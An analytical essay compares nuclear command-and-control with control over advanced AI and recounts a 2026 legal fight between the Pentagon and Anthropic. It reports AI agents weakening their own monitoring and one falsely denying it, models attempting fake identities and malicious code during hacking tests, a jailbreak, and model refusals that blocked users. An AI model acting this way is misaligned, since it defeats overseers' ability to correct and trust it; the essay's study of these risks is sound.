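In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with the nuclear command system, Kos found that presidents consulted advisers but did not always follow their advice, and that most were horrified by the war plans they saw. But consultation is only a custom, and a president can skip it. Several proposals would legally require someone else's consent, mainly for a first strike.

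The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 that the secretary of defense certify to Congress that such an order is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2017 that the secretary of defense certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. A working group at CSIS discussed giving a second key to cabinet members or congressional leaders, and Senator Tom Udall suggested the vice president at a 2017 hearing.

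None of the three witnesses supported Udall's idea. McKeon doubted that it was wise to dilute the president's authority as commander in chief, and Feaver warned against a law that might weaken deterrence. Knight-Boyle also rejects a general two-person rule for the president, because the second official might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree, and the country would then be unable to respond to an attack.

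This objection is strong against a rule that covers retaliation but much weaker against one limited to first strikes. If no attack is under way, there is usually time to find the second official or a designated substitute. The United States might miss a military opportunity because of the delay, but it would keep the ability to retaliate, which is what deterrence mainly requires.

A rule limited to first strikes needs a clear boundary, however. McKeon gave the example of enemy missiles on their launchpads, with good intelligence that the enemy is about to fire them at the United States. He considered that attack imminent, and a president may act against an imminent attack without asking Congress. Other cases are harder to distinguish from preventive war, in which a country strikes because it fears what an enemy might do later. A president who wanted to avoid the second consent could claim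 that an attack was imminent, and a commander would have to decide within minutes whether to believe him. One remedy would be to require consent unless warning systems had detected an attack, but then a strike on the missiles in McKeon's example would also need the second official's consent.

The choice of person matters as much as the boundary. The president appoints the secretary of defense and the attorney general and can dismiss them, so a determined president could look for a replacement who would agree, though a dismissal takes time and alerts other people. The vice president is harder to remove and has won a national election, which partly answers Knight-Boyle's objection that unelected officials should not have a veto over the president. But the vice president usually owes the position to the president. A congressional leader would be more independent, especially one from the other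 party, but might know less about the crisis and have political reasons to refuse.

A second person who only certified that an order was valid and legal would catch an impostor and might catch a war crime, but would not stop a lawful strike that was a terrible decision. To stop one, that person would need the power to refuse for any reason, which is also the power most likely to conflict with the Constitution. No court has settled whether Congress can give an official a veto over the commander in chief. Opponents say it cannot, while supporters of the Markey–Lieu bill reply that a nuclear first strike starts a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

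Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and treats this as an argument for abolishing them. Her objections do not quite establish that sole authority is best. They are strong objections to requiring a second key for retaliation, but for a non-urgent first strike they mostly show that the rule would be hard to draft and pass.

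### Assertive and delegative control

A country can mix assertive control, which keeps the power to fire with political leaders, and delegative control, which lets officers in the field decide. Under Kennedy, the United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe but kept Eisenhower's advance instructions in force.

Britain gives its submarine crews the physical ability to fire but tries to keep the decision with the prime minister, even if the prime minister is dead. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to each submarine's commander, which stays in a safe on board. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an allied navy and using his own judgment. A letter that orders or forbids retaliation gives the commander less discretion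 than Eisenhower's instructions did, although he must still judge whether the government has been destroyed.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said the leadership had to activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich thought the system could make a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who was sure of retaliation after his death could wait when a warning might be false. But a faulty sensor or a broken link could have brought the crew closer to launching by mistake, and they would have had little information to help them correct the error.

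In India and Pakistan, a group decides whether to use nuclear weapons. India's official doctrine of 2003 allows only the civilian political leadership to authorize nuclear retaliation, through a council chaired by the prime minister, and mentions alternate chains of command in case leaders are lost. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also chaired by the prime minister, includes ministers and military chiefs. In principle, a group decision requires the consent of more than one person, which the American system does not. But the army has long dominated nuclear policy in Pakistan, so the civilian members may have little power to refuse.

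Feaver, writing in the early 1990s, explained such differences mainly by time pressure and by relations between civilians and soldiers. A state has reason to delegate control if it might lose its weapons or its leaders in a sudden attack, and to keep control if it distrusts its officers. The theory's predictions are clear when both factors point the same way, but less clear for a state that fears both a surprise attack and its own army.

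Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, tries to resolve that case by asking when leaders hand over the ability to use the weapons. He calls control delegative if they do so in peacetime, conditional if they do so early in a crisis, and assertive if they wait until late in one. He argues that the choice depends on how three factors interact: whether a nearby enemy has stronger conventional forces, how seriously domestic opponents threaten the regime, and how much autonomy the military has. A government that fears being overrun cannot safely wait until the last moment, while one that fears a coup has reason to keep the weapons out of officers' hands for as long as possible. A government that fears both can use conditional control to keep the weapons locked away in peacetime, but it must then hand them over during a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous and officers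 have the least time to question an order.

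## Did the nuclear controls work, and do they carry over to AGI?

As far as the public record shows, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorization. Over 81 years, armed forces have loaded these weapons onto bombers, put them to sea and kept thousands ready to fire within minutes. The absence of such a detonation is not enough by itself to show that the locks, rules and screening worked.

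### What 81 clean years can prove

Suppose that the chance of an accidental or unauthorized detonation somewhere in the world is the same every year, and that each year is independent of the others. If that yearly chance is p, the chance of 81 years without a detonation is (1 − p)⁸¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest yearly risk that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

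The record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 3.6% a year, though much lower risks fit it better.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of a detonation in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

A clean record is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year with 95% confidence would take almost 3,000 clean years.

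Neither assumption is realistic. The risk must have changed as arsenals grew and shrank, and the years were not independent of each other because a flaw in a weapon's design could last for decades. If most of the danger came in the 1950s and 1960s, today's risk could be far below 3.6%. Counting years without a failure cannot show this, so the evidence would have to come from studying the weapons and procedures.

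The record contains even less evidence about the Always requirement. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so nobody knows whether the whole chain from the White House to the missiles would work during a war. *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an unsigned online analysis, points out that if a launch depends on ten components that are each 99% reliable, the whole chain works only about 90% of the time. Exercises can test the components separately but cannot reproduce an attack that is destroying several of them at once.

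### Why Sagan distrusts the record

Sagan's pessimism in *The Limits of Safety* rests on a dispute between two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie 2014), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, summarizes both. According to high reliability theory, good design and management can make very hazardous operations extremely safe, partly by adding backups. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". Small faults in such systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and because there is no slack between the parts, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it.

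Sagan studied the American nuclear force and found that it fitted the second theory. On June 3, 1980, for example, a single faulty chip at the headquarters of North American air defense led its computers to report a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers established that the alarm was false, but this used up some of the few minutes a president would have had to decide how to respond.

Backups can also create dangers. In *On the Brink*, a review of a history of nuclear accidents in The American Scholar, Sagan writes that each added precaution makes a system more complex and encourages its operators to feel safe. In August 2007, a crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles, but each assumed that someone else would. The bomber sat on runways at the two bases for more than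 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. In terms of the keyholder calculation, the checkers were not independent, because each was careless as a result of trusting the others.

Sagan also doubts that military organizations learn enough from their mistakes. In September 1980, a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas dropped a socket from his wrench into the silo of a Titan II missile. The socket pierced the missile, which leaked fuel and exploded hours later, throwing its nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards from the silo. The warhead did not detonate. The Air Force blamed David Livingston, a mechanic and the only person killed, for turning on a fan without orders, although his partner strongly disputed this. Blaming Livingston gave the Air Force less reason to examine the missile's design or the decisions of senior officers.

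In 1961, a B-52 dropped two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of them began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety device had failed. If several devices are supposed to be independent and all but one fail together, their designers have misjudged the danger. Yet according to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, people who knew of such accidents often took the absence of a nuclear explosion as evidence of how safe the weapons were. Sagan therefore wants to shift the burden of proof to those who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and writes that they cannot simply point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

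People sometimes prevented disaster by departing from procedure. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. The think tank Chatham House studied such cases and concluded that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times averted disaster by disobeying protocol. If so, the clean record is partly due to people who did not follow the controls.

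### The case for good design

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, rejects the idea that luck explains the record. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were prudent. On this reading, Petrov's skepticism is evidence that the system worked, because a sensible officer was on duty and had enough time to think.

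The number of incidents cannot settle this disagreement. Chatham House's list, which Borrie reprints, has 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. The chance of getting through all 13 without nuclear use was 88% if each had a 1% chance of ending in it, and 25% if each had a 10% chance. Survival would not be very surprising at either level of risk, so the argument depends on the details of each case, many of which governments still keep secret. Most of these cases concern leaders who might have ordered an attack because of a false alarm or a misread crisis. Such an order would have been authorized, so these cases provide little evidence about the Never requirement.

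The evidence that good design worked is stronger for accidents. After the early crashes and fires, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed strong links and weak links. A strong link keeps power away from the detonators until the weapon receives the proper signals. A weak link reliably fails in an accident, leaving the weapon unable to fire. A contributor to *The bomb again*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a capacitor that always breaks the circuit in a fire. He notes that the designers met a target probability of one in a million by relying on parts whose physical behavior is almost certain. Engineers can burn such a part in a laboratory as often as they like, so they do not have to wait decades for accident statistics.

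According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the risk from weapon accidents had fallen by orders of magnitude by 1995. The group argued against replacing weapons in the arsenal just to make them safer, because a new design would be less reliable without a full nuclear test. The always/never dilemma therefore also applies to warhead design. The Air Force had raised a similar objection to Sandia's devices. Senior officers feared that the devices would reduce readiness, and in the 1970s the service preferred to spend its budget on new weapons.

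A participant in *The bomb again* (2013) disputed the claim that newer designs are safer, replying to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that after every accident or near miss people say the designs have changed, and that they have repeatedly been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust general assurances, but a weaker reason to doubt a part that anyone with a furnace can test. The evidence for the nuclear controls is therefore strongest where they depend on physics, and much more ambiguous where they depend on people and organizations.

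### An earlier attempt to carry the framework over

In 2017, Feaver and Geers asked whether officers who defend computer networks should have pre-delegated authority, as Eisenhower's nuclear commanders did. They found three similarities between the two fields. Malicious code crosses the world faster than any missile. Attackers can surprise defenders by exploiting flaws that only the attackers know about. And the work is so specialized that few political leaders understand it well enough to direct it.

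Despite these similarities, the nuclear solution does not carry over directly to network defense. An attack on a network may do its damage before an officer can collect evidence, so speed favors an automatic response over a delegated one. Surprise makes it hard to set narrow conditions in advance, as Eisenhower tried to do. Authority over network defense might therefore have to be looser than under his instructions and go to people further down the chain of command.

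Feaver and Geers also found two important differences. The first is attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack. A ballistic missile reveals where it came from, but a hacker can work through computers in several countries. In 2008, malicious code spread through US military networks from a flash drive that someone had plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon suspected a foreign intelligence service but could not be sure. It banned flash drives throughout its forces, a step it could take without identifying the culprit.

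The second difference is that most attacks on networks do temporary damage, and the United States tolerates a constant stream of them. Feaver and Geers concluded that the always/never dilemma does not apply to cyber operations quite as it does to nuclear weapons, so political leaders have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation. They saw a case mainly for pre-delegating defensive authority, such as blocking or isolating malicious code, and noted that network administrators already have much of it. They would allow a counterattack without consultation only if nothing else could stop a grievous attack, because the attacking computer might also be running a hospital's systems.

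Their argument about impact has weakened since 2017. They expected attacks to unfold at human speed, in steps that gave defenders several chances to intervene. OpenAI now says that its GPT-6 Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Persuasion (2026) quotes the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. These abilities strengthen the case for automatic defense, but they do little to solve the problem of attribution, which remains a good reason not to automate retaliation.

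### Does AGI resemble a nuclear weapon?

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison in full for AGI, so it has to be assembled from separate literatures. Most work that joins AI and nuclear command is about using AI inside that command, rather than command over the AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment about a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposes principles for using AI responsibly in the nuclear enterprise. *Nuclear Launch Authority* comes closer, because it compares a mistaken missile launch with the mistaken shutdown of a useful AI system, but it does not address who should direct the system.

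The AGI side of this comparison is no longer purely hypothetical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

The most obvious likeness between nuclear weapons and AGI is that the stakes are high, but people disagree about what the stakes of AGI are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt the claim that a country with sole possession of very powerful AI could impose its will on every rival. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country safely disarm a nuclear opponent, because the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems. Fearon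 worries more that AGI will help small groups build biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a government might attack a rival's AGI program merely because it believed the more extreme claims about AGI. Even on Fearon's view, a single serious misuse could be catastrophic, so a government would have reason to want strict controls.

A second similarity is that few organizations control the most capable AI systems, just as few governments control nuclear weapons. This similarity is weaker than it looks because very few people ever have access to a nuclear weapon, while a company may let millions of people instruct its best model. Some developers also publish their models' weights, after which they cannot control who runs the models.

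AGI also creates pressure for speed, both in an emergency and in the race to build it. The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The Air Force's preference for new weapons over safer old ones is a clear nuclear precedent for his concern. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks slowness has dangers too, because a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got would invite miscalculation. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable.

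### Copies and everyday use

An AGI's owner cannot count the copies of its weights that thieves have made, whereas an inspector could have counted the 13 or so American bombs of 1947. But easy copying also lets a government keep the weights at a second data center in case it loses the first, while generals who wanted to disperse their bombs had to wait for someone to build more. Every extra copy needs the same protection, so dispersal makes the Always requirement easier to meet and the Never requirement harder, as it did with bombs in the 1950s.

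Copies of a model also share its faults. If one missile officer is disloyal, his partner is probably still loyal. But if a model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, every copy may misread it, and hundreds could do so at the same time.

Nuclear weapons normally go unused, so locking them hardly disrupts anyone's daily work. Each restriction on an AGI delays somebody's task, so people will constantly press to relax the restrictions. Feaver's paradox of control, in which tight rules drive subordinates to find workarounds, should therefore be at least as strong in an office that relies on AGI as in a missile squadron.

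Constant use also makes misuse harder to find. An order to launch a missile is so unusual that everyone notices it. Suppose instead that a government's AGI receives a million instructions a day, ten of which are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. These numbers are invented, but false alarms usually outnumber real ones in searches for rare events. Staff who see 100 false alarms for every real one will soon expect the next alarm to be false.

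Harmful instructions may also look exactly like legitimate ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who contributed to the Perry World House and RAND collection, observe that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A request to find weaknesses in a power company's network could come from its own security team or from someone who plans to black out a city. Patell and Guest explain that a ban on the dangerous abilities would have to cover any research that might contribute to a weapon, much of which has valuable civilian uses. A PAL can block the one thing a warhead does, but no equally simple lock could block only the harmful uses of an AGI.

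Everyday use does have the great advantage of producing evidence. Researchers can give a model the same task a thousand times and count its failures, whereas nobody can keep repeating the Damascus accident to see how often the warhead survives. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking abilities. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. These 19 failures are more useful for estimating a risk than 81 years of nuclear weapons without one, at least if the models behave in the tests as they would elsewhere.

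### A system that interprets its orders

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes a nuclear weapon as "an instrument rather than an agent". The weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, while the author expects a superintelligent AI to be capable of all three. The Modern War Institute similarly contrasts nuclear security, which ultimately means controlling people, with AI safety, which also means controlling a system that might outwit its builders.

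Unlike a warhead, even an AGI that is trying to be helpful has to work out what its owner meant, because no instruction covers every detail of a long task. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a hypothetical AGI that is ordered to defend a network, interprets the order broadly, and attacks any computer it considers potentially hostile. Curtis LeMay was prepared to interpret his own authority just as broadly. An AGI with a standing instruction, like a general with pre-delegated authority, must judge for itself when the instruction applies.

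In October 2026, OpenAI reported two real cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond their instructions while doing internal coding work. Both agents weakened the systems that monitored them for misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened the monitoring.

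OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct an overzealous agent, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find a way around those too. The false denial is worrying under either explanation, because it could have kept the user from noticing the problem.

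Most nuclear safeguards would not have prevented these cases, because nobody had stolen a code or forged an order. The trouble began after an authorized person gave a valid instruction. The closest nuclear parallel is in how people behaved. For years, Minuteman crews could enable their missiles without an outside code, while Robert McNamara believed he had made this impossible.

An AGI therefore resembles a missile officer in some ways more than it resembles a missile, which makes the best-proven nuclear controls hard to borrow. Developers cannot predict a model's behavior nearly as reliably as engineers can predict how a capacitor will fail in a fire, and Patell and Guest note that current training techniques sometimes fail to produce the behavior a developer intends. The controls that the military applies to people transfer most naturally, such as screening, supervision and a second person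 who can recognize a mistake. Sagan and Tertrais still disagree about how well those controls have worked.

An AGI might also refuse an instruction, and if it did so while the state that depends on it was under attack, it would fail the Always requirement. But Petrov departed from his orders too, and few people now wish he had followed them. A government that trains its AGI to do exactly as instructed gives up the chance of a similar intervention, but if it lets the AGI use its own judgment, it has to accept that the judgment may be wrong.

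## Who has custody of frontier AI now, and what does the state demand?

In the United States, private companies have custody of the most capable AI models. They train the models, keep the weights, run the models for most customers and set the rules of use. The military is one of their customers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was also a civilian custodian, but it was a public body answerable to the president, who could order it to hand over its bombs. The president has no comparable standing power over a company's weights. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went to court over how much an AI supplier may forbid the military to do with its models.

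### What each side holds

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US government uses Anthropic's Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

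The Pentagon therefore already has something close to custody of a working copy, in systems that it or its contractors run. Anthropic keeps the original weights and the ability to make a successor.

Anthropic limits the use of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to decline some tasks, it monitors the commercial version and can intervene, and it makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a weak form of monitoring, which records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the military was purely contractual, so it could not block a Pentagon user who broke it, and Anthropic would probably not have known. Only the training works at all like a permissive action link (PAL), because it puts the restriction inside the model.

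The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. By January 2026, its version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

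### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

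The Pentagon was making an Always demand. Commanders who plan around a model need it to work on every lawful order, without finding out mid-operation that the supplier objects. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic would in effect have held a second key, and it might not have answered the call. The company could fairly reply that it was offering to relax a ban, since without the call the use would have remained prohibited. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

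Anthropic's two restrictions were Never demands. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about accidents. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate such weapons, given the harm a mistake would do. The objection to surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A contract that permits all lawful uses gives no protection against them, and the nuclear Never requirement leaves the same gap.

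Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

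On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

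OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time, took the opposite position on operations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a staff meeting that they might approve of one military action and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Beadon, Moody and colleagues quote the remark on Techdirt from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. Altman's position keeps the company out of the chain of command, as the Pentagon wants, and leaves the judgment about each operation entirely to the government.

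### Two designations and two courts

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The government had never before applied the label to an American company, according to the California court's March ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). The two statutes sent the dispute to different courts, and the outcomes differed partly because the statutes are worded differently.

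| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

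In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no means of doing so, and the government offered no evidence in response. It argued instead that it no longer trusted the company, partly because of Anthropic's hostility in the press. Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

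Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he designated it a threat. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. These actions are strong evidence about the government's motives but weaker evidence about the risk, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. The six-month phase-out is harder to explain, because keeping Claude in use that long would have been reckless if it endangered troops, unless the Pentagon could not do without it.

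The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

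The two rulings disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but they also concern different sets of government actions. Lin also considered the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, under the broader statute.

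The legal scope of a designation may matter less than how nervous it makes other companies. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law-firm note, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude under Section 3252 for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. After the September ruling, however, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

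On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

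### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain actions. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. The majority accepted the argument that the Pentagon therefore could not be sure the model would perform when needed.

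The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" to mean only declining to allow it. Under this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the statute can apply to what Anthropic does regardless of its reasons.

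This is a sound statement of the Always requirement. A system that refuses a lawful order fails the commander, whatever the supplier's intentions. Pakistan similarly worried that American locks might let the United States disable its arsenal. Katsas also addressed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter a delivered model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said at the May hearing that it hardly mattered whether one considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then. A military that wants to stay current needs new models regularly, and the supplier controls the training of each one.

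The facts in Lin's ruling make the risk look smaller. The refusals she describes affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The disagreement about the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, and the government produced no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden restriction. The tests could still miss one, because no set of tests covers every situation a war could produce.

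Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the majority's reading of the law treats any contractor as a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. In her view, Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

Her objection is stronger because the government conceded in California that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Every developer trains its models and could build in a refusal. Anthropic stood out because it announced its limits and argued for them in public. A supplier that concealed its restrictions would be more dangerous to the Pentagon, yet the majority's rule gives suppliers a reason not to disclose them.

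In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government can just not buy a model that does not meet its needs.

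These positions are closer than February's rhetoric suggests. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. They disagree about whether it may also label the company a security risk and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government has a practical reason to want this, because the Pentagon could otherwise end up using Claude inside a contractor's product. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appear to have ways to deal with subcontractors.

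### Government limits on who may use a model

While the Pentagon was demanding fewer restrictions on its own use of AI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the company cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Masnick, also writing on Techdirt, says the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. The government lifted the restrictions after several weeks of dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

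The order was a Never measure and, as usual, it made the Always requirement harder to meet. It kept the models from foreign adversaries but also cut off allies and American customers. RUSI points out that any foreign user now knows Washington can end access to a frontier model overnight.

An executive order from early June created a more regular procedure, in which developers voluntarily let the government examine the most capable models before anyone else does. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that the National Security Agency is responsible for defining which models count, and that the government has four weeks to consider each one. It also reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. In August the administration refused to publish its framework for access.

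Leicht considers government control of this kind inevitable and partly justified, since the dangers are real and companies can offer only probabilistic assurances. He objects to secret criteria, which would concentrate power in the intelligence agencies, and wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to share that power. RUSI sees a useful contrast in the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in published law.

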